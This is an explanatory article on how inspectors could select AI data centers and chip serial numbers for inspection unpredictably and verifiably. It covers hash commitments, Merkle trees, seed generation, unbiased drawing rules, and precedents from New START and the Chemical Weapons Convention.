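# How to select AI facilities and chip serial numbers for inspection unpredictably and verifiably

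## What a selection for inspection has to achieve

Random selection is a way to check a long list of declared objects by examining a few chosen by chance. Financial auditors use it to check accounts. In proposed agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), the objects would be data centers and the AI chips inside them. These chips are specialized processors, such as NVIDIA's H100, that developers link together by the thousand to train large models. Training at the largest scale needs so many of them that states could enforce limits on AI by tracking the hardware. Each state would declare its chips, and inspectors would visit to check the declaration.

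*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have each state register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips and, where available, their serial numbers, and the state would update it at least every 90 days. For export controls, a case closer to present practice, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces them, or accredited auditors could visit data centers and check the serial numbers of a random sample of exported chips.

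The inspectorate, meaning the body or state that carries out the inspection, would make two random selections, or draws. It would first draw a data center from the national list. Once its team has arrived, it would draw serial numbers from that site's list and ask to see those chips. The host, meaning the inspected state and the operators of its facilities, writes and declares both lists. Sampling keeps the workload manageable. Shavit (2023) estimates in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that one inspector might examine at least 1,000 chips a year, while also checking each chip's activity logs and looking for signs of tampering. At 1,000 a year, inspecting all the chips at a site with 10,000 would take one inspector ten years, while a sample of 59 would take about three weeks.

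### What each side fears

The inspectorate worries that a host will prepare a site before the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recount a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas that carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Such staging takes time, and it takes much less effort if the host knows where the inspectors will look. Moving real chips into place takes even less effort, since they generally sit in servers that staff can pull out and load onto a truck.

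The host has its own worries. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expects chip users to object that inspections would expose their data and software to "spies and saboteurs", and Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, add concerns about privacy and sovereignty. These fears need not rule out inspections. Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union went as far as sharing the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. But the host may also suspect that a selection described as random was deliberate. Suppose a national list has 40 data centers and inspectors visit the one that serves the host's military three times in a row. If each selection were random, the probability of this would be 1 in 64,000. The host would suspect espionage but could not prove it, and inspectors who had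 chosen fairly could not prove that either.

A cap on visits helps only somewhat, because an inspectorate can still use every visit on the site it most wants to see. Scher and colleagues allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one state (these are short-notice visits to a suspected site, modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention), and the US–Russian New START treaty allowed 18 inspections a year.

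Other states fear collusion. In the draft treaty, the Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and its decisions need consensus. A third country that has given up its own large training runs might wonder whether the two had agreed to protect each other's suspect sites by steering each draw toward a compliant one and presenting the result as random. The selection therefore has to produce evidence that satisfies that country as well as the inspectorate and the host.

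### A sample of 59 chips

Take a site whose declared list has 10,000 serial numbers, and suppose that 500 of those chips are missing because the host has shipped them elsewhere. A single random check has a 95% chance of finding its chip in place. The chance that 59 random checks all find theirs is roughly 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times, or 4.8%. So the sample exposes at least one missing chip with a probability of about 95%. In general, if a fraction q of the chips is missing and the inspectorate wants to detect this with probability p, it needs a sample of size s, where

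s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

With p = 0.95 and q = 0.05, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the inspectorate needs 59 checks. This number depends heavily on the fraction of chips missing but hardly at all on the length of the list. If 5,000 chips were missing out of 100,000, the inspectorate would still need 59 checks, but if only 100 of the 10,000 chips were missing, it would need nearly 300.

Shavit derives a longer version of this formula for catching a forbidden training run. In that version, q is the share of chips that took part in the run, multiplied by the chance that a participating chip has kept a trace of it. A participating chip has a 95% chance of keeping a trace over a 30-day period if it saves a snapshot of its memory at random moments, once every ten days on average. Another factor accounts for runs that last longer than one inspection period.

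If the host learns the 59 serial numbers a day early, it can check which ones belong to missing chips. On average, there will be about three. The host can bring those chips back or put their serial numbers on dummies. The inspectors then count all 59 chips as present while about 497 others are still missing. They no longer have a 95% chance of detecting a missing chip, even though their sample is the same size.

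The calculation also assumes that an inspector can tell a real chip from a fake. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number and confirming with a cryptographic test of the powered-on chip. Sampling from a declared list cannot reveal a data center that the host never declared.

### Four requirements

A selection that keeps the full value of those 59 checks, and that all sides can accept, has to meet four separate requirements.

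1. Unpredictability: before the draw, the host can do no better than chance at guessing the result.
2. Secrecy: after the draw, the host learns nothing of the result until a moment set in advance, such as the team's arrival at the gate.
3. Freedom from bias: nobody, the inspectorate included, can push the result toward or away from any entry on the list.
4. Checkability: afterward, the host and other states can confirm from the transcript, the full record of the draw, that the selection followed the agreed rule.

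A selection can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others. If an official picks a site on a whim and tells no one, the choice is secret and the host may find it hard to predict, but the official may be acting on a grudge, and no one can check how the site was chosen. A televised lottery machine is unpredictable, fair and open to any viewer, but its choice is not secret, because the host can watch too.

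Bias in the selection can greatly reduce the probability of detection. If the host can look at the draw of 59 chips, find an excuse to void it, and demand one replacement, the probability falls from 95% to about 91%. If the host can choose among twenty draws, it finds a clean sample more often than not, and the probability falls to about 37%.

Secrecy and checkability conflict. A draw is easiest for outsiders to check when the inspectorate publishes the list, the rule and the seed, which is the random number from which the rule computes the selection. Anyone with a laptop can then recompute the result, including the host. Holding the draw in private is the easiest way to keep it secret, but outsiders then have to trust whoever ran it.

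The conflict is mild for serial numbers, because the inspectors are already in the building and can start checking within minutes of the draw. It is serious for sites, because the team has to travel. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any registered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, and their draft gives a state 24 hours to open a suspected site after the Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection. During a delay that long, the host must not know where the team is going. The inspectorate must also be unable to change the selection, or a later check of the draw would prove very little. It therefore has to publish something at the time of the draw that commits it to the result without revealing the site.

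### The cryptographic tools

A selection starts from random bits, which are zeros and ones that are equally likely and independent of each other, like tosses of a fair coin. A block of these bits, commonly 256, makes a seed. The rule that turns the seed into a selection involves no chance, so anyone who applies it to the same seed and the same declared list gets the same 59 serial numbers. The seed has to be long. A four-digit seed allows only 10,000 different samples, and a host could compute them all beforehand and use them to decide which chips to remove.

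A cryptographic hash function turns any input, from a single character to a whole database, into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 gives 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, and a small change in the input gives an output that looks unrelated. For example, the SHA-256 hash of the character 7 begins 7902699b, and the hash of 8 begins 2c624232. Nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover an unknown input from its hash except by guessing inputs and hashing each guess.

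Hashes are a simple way to make a commitment, a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. A good commitment is hiding, meaning the published value gives others no usable information about the secret, and binding, meaning the owner cannot later reveal a different secret that matches it.

Suppose that on Monday the inspectorate draws site 7 from a national list of 40 for a visit on Wednesday, and publishes the hash of 7. At the gate on Wednesday, it announces the number, and the host computes the hash and sees that it matches. The hash is binding, because if the inspectorate had switched to site 12 on Tuesday, the hashes would differ. But it doesn't hide the choice, because on Monday afternoon the host could simply hash 1, 2, 3 and so on until 7 matched. Even a sound hash function can't prevent this when the list has only 40 entries, since a computer can try them all in an instant.

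The inspectorate can prevent this by adding a salt, a block of random bits, to the secret before hashing. It draws 256 fresh bits, puts them after the site number, publishes the hash of the whole string and keeps the salt secret until Wednesday. To test a guess of "site 7", the host would also have to guess the salt, and there are about 10^77 possible salts. At the gate, the inspectorate discloses the site number and the salt, and the host recomputes the hash to check that it matches the published one.

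The inspectorate needs a new salt every time, because the host learns the old one at the first opening and would again need at most 40 guesses. It also needs a fixed format, with two digits for the site and a set length for the salt. Otherwise, a string beginning with 12 could mean either site 1 or site 12. The same method works for longer secrets. If the owner of a list wants to open its entries one at a time, a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one, makes that possible.

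A commitment proves only that the inspectorate did not change its choice after Monday. The inspectorate could still have picked site 7 out of spite before committing to it. An unbiased selection needs a seed that no single party controls. The parties can generate the seed together or take it from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes signed, time-stamped random numbers at fixed intervals.

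A digital signature shows who published a message and exactly what it said. The signer uses a private key to compute a string from the message, and anyone can check that string against the signer's public key. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed, so a host that has signed its declared list cannot plausibly say later that it submitted a different one. Signing does not keep the list secret, and a signed list can still be false. Someone who obtains the private key can also forge signatures. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, raise this problem for chips that would report their own location, since anyone who extracts a chip's private key can make it appear to be somewhere else.

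### What AI verification proposals specify

Proposals for verifying AI agreements already use some of these tools for other purposes. In Shavit's scheme, a developer first hands over only hashes of its training records, and later supplies the records inside a computing cluster that both sides trust, where they must match the hashes. Inspections are common in the proposals. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare in *How to Catch a GPU*, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes periodic or surprise inspections as deployable now. The proposals often specify who chooses what to inspect. Shavit has the inspecting side request chips by serial number, Avellar and Grunewald have BIS or accredited auditors generate the random list when they call chips in for checking, and Scher and colleagues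 leave challenge inspections to the Executive Council, which acts on credible information about a particular site. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors confirm that a random sample of the expected chips is present at each declared data center. But the proposals mostly leave open how to make the choice and how to show that it was fair. Shavit works out the sample size in detail, but the sections on inspection and sampling give no procedure for the draw. Wasil and colleagues have inspectors match chip identifiers to declared inventories, but their main text has no rule for picking the sites or the chips. Articles I to XI of the draft treaty, which cover the chip register, continuous on-site verification and challenge inspections, contain no random selection. Avellar and Grunewald's chapter on locating chips does not explain how BIS would make its random list or convince a chip owner that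 it was random.

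## Fix the list and the drawing rule before any random number exists

These proposals mostly leave open the procedure for the draw. First, the host fixes its declared list and both sides fix the rule that turns a seed into a selection. Only then does anyone generate the seed. The order also matters to election auditors, who check reported results against a random sample of paper ballots. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) describes how Colorado makes its seed from 20 rolls of 10-sided dice in a public ceremony. It warns that someone who knew the seed before the ballots were in their final order might arrange for the audit to draw ballots that support a false result. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) calls for officials to generate the seed only after publishing the reported outcome and the electronic record of each vote.

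### What a host can do with a known seed

At the site with 10,000 declared chips, 500 of them missing, the rule might use the seed to pick 59 positions on the list. If the host learns the seed while it can still rearrange the list, it can run the rule and fill those positions with the serial numbers of chips that are present. It can do this without removing or inventing any serial numbers, and the inspectors are then certain to find nothing wrong.

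One precaution is to mix a hash of the list into the seed, so that any change to the list changes the whole draw. The host can then no longer place false entries where it knows the draw will miss them, but it can still grind, which means trying many versions of an input it controls until the selection is favorable. The host shuffles its list, computes the draw, and shuffles again if the sample includes a false entry. About 5% of the possible orderings give a sample that misses every false entry, so 59 shuffles give the host a 95% chance of finding such an ordering, by the same arithmetic that gave the inspectorate its sample size.

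The search takes almost no time. According to Rivest's *Consistent Sampling with Replacement* (2018), a typical laptop can compute about a million SHA-256 hashes a second, so the host could make 59 tries in under a second even if the rule hashes all 10,000 entries for every draw. A bigger sample doesn't help much. With 300 checks, only about one ordering in six million is clean, and the host would need about 18 million tries for a 95% chance of finding one. At roughly 330 hashes a try (300 for the draw and a few dozen to update the hash of the list), the laptop would finish in less than two hours.

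Besides shuffling the list, a host that already knows the seed could get new tries by changing which chips it declares. With 58 spare chips in a storeroom, it could declare anywhere from none to all of them, which allows at least 59 different lists. It could also claim to have found a clerical error and change the list to correct it. Fixing the list before the seed exists prevents this, because any order the host picks then has the same 4.8% chance of giving a clean sample.

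### Freezing a confidential list

A full inventory shows how much computing power a site has and of what kind, so the host may want to disclose only the entries that the inspectors draw. Signing the list and handing it over would fix it but reveal every entry. The host could instead publish one salted hash of the whole list, which would fix it without revealing it, but proving a single entry would later require disclosing all 10,000.

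A Merkle tree solves this. The host generates a separate random salt for each entry and hashes the two together to make a leaf. It then hashes the leaves in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. For four chips with leaves A, B, C and D, the host computes hash(A, B) and hash(C, D), then hashes those two values together to get the root. The host signs and publishes the root, the number of entries and the date.

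To open the third entry later, the host discloses that entry's serial number and salt, along with D and hash(A, B). The inspector computes C from the serial number and salt, then hash(C, D), then the root, and checks that root against the published one. Each level of the tree adds one hash to this proof. A list of 100,000 chips needs 17 levels, because 16 levels hold only 65,536 leaves and 17 hold 131,072. The host fills the unused leaves with an agreed blank value. Each proof therefore needs 17 hashes, or 544 bytes with SHA-256, and opening 59 entries takes at most 1,003 hashes, about 32 kilobytes.

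The proof also fixes the entry's position, since the left and right turns from the root to the leaf give its number in binary. This prevents a host that has to open entry 7 from opening entry 8 instead.

Every leaf needs its own salt, or an inspector could guess entries just as the host could guess an unsalted site number. The inspector could do this because serial numbers are often sequential and the proof for one chip contains the leaf of the chip next to it.

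The two sides may also distrust each other's choice of hash function. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) has each side pick one and joins the two outputs end to end. To swap an entry, the host would have to find two inputs that collide under both functions. Joining the outputs does not improve secrecy, because a flaw in either function could leak part of the entry.

### Declaring everything and revealing it in steps

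Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, apply the Merkle tree to a harder negotiation, over North Korea's nuclear weapons. The United States wants a complete declaration at the start, but North Korea does not want to hand over a list that could be used for targeting. Under their scheme, North Korea would commit to the whole declaration at once but publish only the root, then reveal sites one at a time as the talks progressed.

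The scheme lays a grid over North Korea, with lines one minute of latitude and longitude apart, and gives each of the 151,200 grid points its own leaf. Each leaf holds a commitment either to the details of a site or to the fact that there is none. Only about 100 to 200 sites are expected, so nearly all the leaves commit to no site, but an outsider can't tell which ones. If the United States suspects activity at a place, it names the coordinates, and North Korea proves whether it declared a site there. A declared site can wait for a later inspection, but if none was declared, a special inspection has to show that nothing forbidden is going on there.

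Each site's entry has two layers. The outer layer holds the type of facility, its coordinates and its status, along with a hash of the inner layer, which lists the warheads, missiles and nuclear material. The host can therefore reveal that a site exists long before it reveals what is there. The outer layer also includes a random number from the host, which serves as a salt, and another from the inspectors, which proves that the host made the commitment after receiving it.

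A state could seal a list of data centers in the same way, with chip counts in the inner layer. With 150 sites on the map's 151,200 points, a random draw would hit a site only about once in a thousand tries, so the host would also have to number its sites in a second, shorter tree. Each entry opened there would have to match its leaf on the map. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, combines sealed declarations with random selection for missile silos. In its scheme, a state protects its declaration cryptographically, publicly available random numbers select silos, and satellite images show whether those silos are empty.

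A commitment proves that a list hasn't changed since the host published the root, but not that the list is true or complete. A host could enter 10,000 invented serial numbers and get a root that looks like any other. Philippe and colleagues rely on inspectors to address both problems by checking whether opened entries are correct and whether suspected sites are missing from the list. They add that North Korea might prefer to choose the order in which entries are opened, although random selection would give the United States more confidence. If a host could choose the order for chip inspections, it could open every compliant site and keep delaying the rest.

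### Entries, duplicates and chips in transit

Both sides need to agree on the exact format of each entry, because "SN 0123", "sn0123" and "123" have unrelated hashes. In *Simple Random Candidate Selection*, a proposal for choosing committee members by lot, Hoffman has the organizer publish each name with the exact bytes that will be hashed. Thomson (2023) points out in *A Verifiable Random Selection Process* that two text strings can look identical on screen but differ as bytes. For chips, a fixed-length serial number in capital letters and digits, with no spaces, avoids most of these problems. Both sides also have to agree on whether an entry is a chip, a circuit board or a whole server.

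The list should have a canonical order, one determined by the entries alone, such as ascending serial number, so that the host cannot choose where each entry goes. Sorting also lets the host show that a chip is not on the list by opening the two neighboring entries between which its serial number would fall. Inspectors who find a chip in a server room can then check whether the host declared it, which Baker suggests as a way to find undeclared chips at declared sites.

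Duplicate entries can hide missing chips. Suppose the host leaves its 500 missing chips off the list and enters 500 of the remaining 9,500 twice, keeping the total at 10,000. Every entry then leads to a real chip. A sample of 59 reveals the deception only if it includes both copies of the same serial number, which has a probability of about 1.7%. If the list had included every chip once, the same sample would have had a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip.

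If the inspectorate holds the full list, a computer can find every duplicate instantly, but duplicates are harder to find in a sealed list. In a sorted list, the two copies are next to each other, so the 59 draws have a 99.8% chance of revealing a duplicate if the host also opens the neighbors of each drawn entry. But a host that enters serial numbers twice may also break the sorting, for instance by copying whole blocks, and would then be much less likely to be caught. It is safer to check the full list before the freeze, using a program both sides have read and a computer both sides trust.

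The lists also have to cover chips that are moving. Baker sketches an agreement under which AI chips may be only in production, data center, storage or destruction facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time. Every chip then belongs on exactly one list at any moment. If the cut-off is midnight UTC on Sunday, a chip that left one site on Saturday evening and reaches another on Tuesday goes on the transit list, with both addresses and the expected arrival. A facility would also have to keep each chip for a minimum period after receiving it, so that it can't answer every request by claiming it has just shipped the chip.

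The draft treaty's register can be 90 days old, which is too old to draw from. If 2% of a site's chips fail or move between the register's cut-off and the visit, a sample of 59 will contain on average about one chip that is missing for an honest reason, and inspectors will have to investigate each missing chip individually. The host should therefore freeze a fresh list shortly before each draw.

### Amendments after the cut-off

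The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, selects ten voting members of its nominating committee by lot each year. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, recommends publishing the list of volunteers early enough to settle disputes, and then never changing its numbering. Volunteers whose eligibility is in doubt stay on the list, and if one is drawn and turns out to be ineligible, the organizer skips that person and draws one more. Anyone who complains after the deadline about being left off is not added, because adding or deleting an entry then would change the length of the list and could change every selection.

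Most of this carries over to chips, except the rule that ineligible entries can be skipped freely. Volunteers gain little by becoming ineligible after the draw, but a host gains a great deal if it can remove a missing chip from the sample by reporting that it broke down last week. An entry should therefore stay in the sample once the seed has picked it, and the host should have to account for the chip. Corrections go into the next version of the list, and if that version includes the previous root, nobody can change earlier versions unnoticed.

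The host also has to publish its root in one agreed place. Otherwise it could post roots for a dozen different lists in obscure places online and, once the seed is public, point to the one that suits it best.

### From a seed to a selection

The rule needs many random numbers, but a seed is only one. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons*, a 2019 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a short program that hashes the seed together with a counter. Each counter value gives a new number, so the program can produce as many as the draw needs. The rule must then convert each number into a position on the list.

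The obvious drawing rule, which is to divide the random number by the length of the list and keep the remainder (modulo), can favor some entries over others. Suppose the list has 40,000 entries, numbered from 0, and the random number has 16 bits, so it lies between 0 and 65,535. Two numbers, 5 and 40,005, give remainder 5, but only one gives remainder 30,000, because 70,000 is out of range. Entries 0 to 25,535 each have double the chance of the other 14,464.

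A host that knows the rule can exploit this without knowing the seed. If 2,000 of the 40,000 chips are missing and all of them are listed last, each draw has about a 3% chance of picking one, instead of 5%. The chance that 59 draws expose a missing chip falls from 95% to about 84%. The canonical order limits this only if the host can't choose which chips to divert, and it usually can.

Rejection sampling removes the bias. The program discards any number that is 40,000 or higher and takes the next one, so every entry corresponds to exactly one accepted number. Here it keeps about 61% of the numbers and needs about 97 of them for 59 draws. NIST calls this the simple discard method in its recommendation for random number generators. For programs that can't have a variable running time, NIST allows modulo if the random number has at least 64 more bits than the length of the list requires, which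 makes the bias negligible. A 256-bit hash is long enough for any list of chips.

*Random problems with R* (Ottoboni and Stark, 2018) describes a similar flaw in R, a respected statistics language, which scaled a random fraction up to the size of the list and rounded down. For lists just under 2^31 entries, about two billion, some entries could be nearly twice as likely to be picked as others. For a million entries, the ratio was at most about 1.0004. No inspectorate would notice a bias that small on a chip list, but a host who wanted to reject a result could cite any bias, and the correct method takes no extra effort.

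The draw also has to avoid picking the same entry twice. One option is to carry out the first 59 steps of a shuffle. The program draws from all 10,000 entries, removes the one it picked, draws from the remaining 9,999, and continues until it has picked 59. Eastlake does this for the IETF and gives an example with 25 volunteers. The first random value, divided by 25, leaves a remainder of 16, which selects volunteer 17. The program divides the second value by 24, the third by 23, and so on.

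Another option is to rank the entries. Rivest gives each entry a ticket number, computed by hashing the seed together with the entry's label, and selects the entries with the lowest numbers. If the inspectorate later expands the sample from 59 chips to 80, it keeps the first 59 and continues down the same ranking. Removing an entry doesn't change the order of the others. In Thomson's example, a committee rules out blue in advance, then draws three paint colors. The lowest tickets go to lavenderblush, blue and darkgoldenrod, so the committee replaces blue with mediumvioletred, the next color in the ranking.

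Thomson regards this stability as an advantage because only the labels need to be fixed before the randomness arrives, and organizers could still add or remove entries for good reasons. That is too permissive for an inspection. A host that knows the seed could rank its own list, delete any missing chips among the lowest 59, and then delete any missing chips that take their place. It would need to delete only about three of 10,000 entries, which would look like routine updates. If the host could invent serial numbers, each would have a 99.4% chance of staying out of the sample, and the host could replace the few that didn't. Ranking protects against reordering, but the whole list still has to be final before the seed exists.

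Ranking by serial number also requires the serial numbers, and an inspectorate that holds only a Merkle root doesn't have them. It can instead draw positions in the list, and the host then opens the entries at those positions. *k-Cut* (2018), a paper on sampling ballots, describes the same two approaches, selecting ballots either by a number printed on each one or by their place in an agreed listing.

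Eastlake considers a seed of 40 random bits adequate for the IETF's committee, but 40 bits are far too few for selecting chips. A laptop could hash all of the roughly one trillion possible seeds in about 13 days, and the host of an AI data center has far more computing power. A 256-bit seed has too many possible values for anyone to try them all in advance, although it cannot produce every one of the roughly 2^517 possible samples of 59 chips from a list of 10,000.

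### Weighted draws

Every serial number should usually have the same chance of being drawn, but the inspectorate may want to visit large sites more often, much as the chemical weapons inspectorate gives some plants more weight. Suppose one of the 40 data centers on a national list has 50,000 of the country's 400,000 chips. Its chance of being picked in a single draw is 2.5% if all sites are weighted equally and 12.5% if they are weighted by number of chips.

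The weighted draw is easy to do with whole numbers. The sites take consecutive numbers in list order, one per chip, from 1 to 400,000. The program then draws one number by rejection sampling and selects the site that holds it. To draw several sites by ranking, it can compute −ln(t)/w for each site, where t is the site's ticket as a fraction between 0 and 1 and w is its weight, and take the sites with the lowest values. A site's chance of ranking first is then exactly proportional to its weight. Two computers may round logarithms differently, so the rule must also fix the precision.

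Weights also change how the host can manipulate the list before it is frozen. If every entry has an equal chance, the host can lower a suspect site's chance by splitting other sites into several entries. For example, if it splits ten harmless data centers into five buildings each and lists each building separately, the list grows from 40 entries to 80, and the suspect site's chance falls from 2.5% to 1.25%. Splitting has no effect when the draw is weighted by chips. The host would instead have to understate the number of chips at the suspect site, which is riskier because inspectors who visit can count them. The agreement should define what counts as one site and freeze the weights along with the list.

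### Leaving no choices open

Each detail that the rule leaves open lets someone choose among more versions of the draw. Suppose the rule doesn't say whether the list runs upward or downward, whether numbering starts at 0 or 1, whether the program hashes the seed as text or as raw bytes, whether the counter goes before or after the seed, whether the lowest or the highest tickets win, and which of two common hash functions applies. Together, these six choices allow 64 versions of the draw. If the host can make them after seeing the seed, it has a 96% chance of finding a version that selects none of the 500 missing chips. An inspectorate with the same freedom would have about an 80% chance of finding a version that selects a particular site out of 40, and could defend each choice as a reasonable reading of the rule.

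NIST therefore wants users of public random numbers to specify everything in advance. In its example, an election office drawing polling places to audit writes a statement naming the source and time of the random number, the list of polling places, how many it will draw, and what it will do if the source fails. The statement also includes hashes of the program and of every supporting file. The office publishes a hash of the whole package, and later computes the seed by hashing the statement's hash together with the random number. For a draw of chips, the statement would also include the Merkle root, the number of entries, the sample size, and a rule for when inspectors may extend the sample. The statement should allow only one seed for each frozen list, as the election-auditing method *SOBA* (2011) requires.

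Published code settles many details that a written description misses, but software written to the same description can still behave differently across machines and versions. *vVote* (2014), a voting system for the Australian state of Victoria, avoided expanding a seed into a longer random sequence, partly because independently written programs might not reproduce it. *Randompack* (2026), a software library that draws unbiased whole numbers and random subsets, is designed partly to give reproducible results across platforms. The rule here is short enough that the host and the inspectorate can each write their own program from the text and compare the results.

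Test cases make that comparison meaningful. Each consists of an invented list, an invented seed and the correct selection, along with the intermediate values, so that engineers can see where two programs' calculations start to differ. Some should cover rare events, such as a rejected number, a draw that lands on the last entry, or a list with a duplicate, which the program should refuse. At least one should use a list as long as a real one. Eastlake's original reference code handled at most 255 volunteers, and the 2004 version handles up to 65,535, which is enough for selecting a committee but not for a data center with 100,000 chips.

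## Letting the inspecting side choose

Once the list is final, the simplest way to pick from it is to let the inspectorate choose, which requires no shared seed and no cooperation from the host. Two arms-control agreements have worked roughly this way. Under New START, the United States and Russia each picked which of the other's nuclear bases to visit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an international secretariat must pick certain chemical plants at random. It publishes its method but carries out the draw itself.

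### New START: naming the site after landing

New START limited each country to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the earlier START treaty had credited every missile of a given type with the same number of warheads, while New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. Inspectors therefore had to look at individual missiles, which they could tell apart by a unique identifier, like a chip's serial number. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the host applied the identifiers using its own technology, could not change them afterward, and gave the other side a list.

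An inspection followed a fixed sequence:

1. The inspecting state gave advance notice that a team was coming, without naming the site.
2. The team flew to an agreed point of entry.
3. Within four hours of arriving, the team leader named the site.
4. Within one further hour, the host restricted movements at that site.
5. The host had 24 hours from the naming of the site to bring the team there.
6. After a briefing at the site, the inspectors named the individual missile whose warheads they wanted to count.

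If a team landed at 8 a.m., it had to name the site by noon. The host had to restrict movements by 1 p.m. and get the team to the site by noon the next day. If too few of the items due for inspection were present, the team could pick another site, so a host gained little by emptying a base.

The inspectors chose the missile last for the same reason that a chip list has to be final before the draw. In the briefing, the host had to state how many warheads each missile carried before it knew which one the inspectors would choose, so any false number risked being caught. The inspectors used sampling only for the slower job of counting warheads, which they did on a single deployed missile. They read the identifiers of all the non-deployed missiles that were at the site when the restrictions took effect.

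The timetable suits missiles better than chips. A missile is hard to move within an hour, and a satellite may see the move. The 500 missing chips from the earlier example would fit in 63 eight-chip servers, which a truck or two could carry. If the host keeps them within an hour's drive, it can return them before the restrictions start. Once the restrictions start, no inspector is at the gate for up to 23 hours, and satellite images can't show whether a truck is carrying servers or furniture. The annex also exempts vehicles and containers on the roads between separate parts of one facility until they reach an inspection site. On a large data center campus, the same exemption would let the host keep servers in vehicles on those roads.

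Neither government had to show that its choices were fair, because neither had promised to choose at random. Both had the same number of inspections, so a state that felt singled out could target the other's sites in return. But an international inspectorate has no data centers of its own, so a host that felt singled out could not respond this way. And a third country that suspected two powers of sparing each other's sites could not check this by watching them choose.

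New START expired on February 5, 2026, with no active negotiations on a successor, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). The United States had tried to restart inspections in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, citing US support for Ukraine among other reasons, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that Russia offered in September 2025 to keep to the numerical limits for another year, but without verification. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two sides had agreed to keep talking.

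### The Chemical Weapons Convention: a published formula

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects civilian industry as well as weapons sites. The largest group of industrial sites on its lists makes ordinary organic chemicals, but some of these sites could be converted to make weapons. In 2024, 4,441 sites in this group, across 80 states, were open to inspection, and the OPCW inspected 137 of them, about 3% (OPCW, 2025).

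The Convention requires the OPCW's secretariat to choose these sites at random, weighted by an equitable geographical spread, by what the secretariat knows about each site, and by proposals from member states. It doesn't specify the weights, and states have argued about them ever since. *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Sengupta and Hassan, 2018) traces the successive formulas. From 2002 to 2007, the secretariat first drew a state, each with an equal chance, and then a site within that state. With 77 states, the only site in a country had a 1 in 77 chance of being chosen in a given draw, while each site in a country with 1,000 sites had a 1 in 77,000 chance.

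The current method dates from 2012, and OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology for the Selection* (2011) sets it out in full. Each site gets a relevance score:

score = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

N is the number of relevant plants on the site. M is 3 if the site makes between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year and 1 otherwise. G is 1, 3 or 7 depending on the type of product. P is 7 if any plant makes chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in nerve agents and mustard gas, and 1 otherwise. If the site has been inspected in the past ten years, A is the number of years since the last inspection divided by ten. Otherwise A is 1.

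A site with four plants, 5,000 tonnes of output, the most sensitive product type, a phosphorus plant and no earlier inspection scores 8 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1 = 1,176. A site with one small plant and nothing sensitive scores 1.

The secretariat then sorts the sites into four pools. It ranks each state's uninspected sites by score and puts the top third in pool A, the middle third in B and the bottom third in C. Sites that have already been inspected go into pool D. The secretariat sets aside some inspections for pool D, then assigns 85% of the remaining inspections to pool A, 10% to B and 5% to C.

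Within a pool, a state with n sites gets 1 + √n/2 geographical points and 1 + √S/2 technical points, where S is the sum of its sites' scores. Its chance of selection in one draw is the average of its share of the pool's geographical points and its share of the pool's technical points. The state's sites divide the part of that chance that comes from geographical points equally, and the part that comes from technical points in proportion to their scores.

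Suppose a pool contains only two states. The larger has 100 sites with a total score of 10,000, and the smaller has 4 sites with a total score of 400. The geographical points are 6 and 2, which gives shares of 75% and 25%. The technical points are 51 and 11, which gives shares of 82% and 18%. On average, the larger state has a 79% chance of receiving the inspection and the smaller a 21% chance, so the average site in the smaller state is almost seven times as likely to be selected as the average site in the larger one. If every site had the same chance, the split between the states would be 96% to 4%.

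Scores have a limited effect on a site's chance of selection because the geographical half doesn't use them. If one of the smaller state's four sites scores 200 and another scores 10, their chances in this draw are about 7.6% and 3.3%, so a score 20 times as high little more than doubles the chance.

Sengupta and Hassan compared rules for the geographical part of such formulas by the number of violating states each rule would be expected to expose. In one of their cases, giving every state an equal chance exposed 0.949 states on average, the current rule 0.978, and the best possible rule 0.982, so a better rule would add little by that measure. But because the current rule uses a square root, a host can reduce the geographical share per entry by splitting its sites into several entries. If the larger state in the example split its 100 entries into 400, its geographical share would rise only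 from 75% to 85%, and the share per entry would fall by more than two thirds.

### Trial runs, the freeze and the official run

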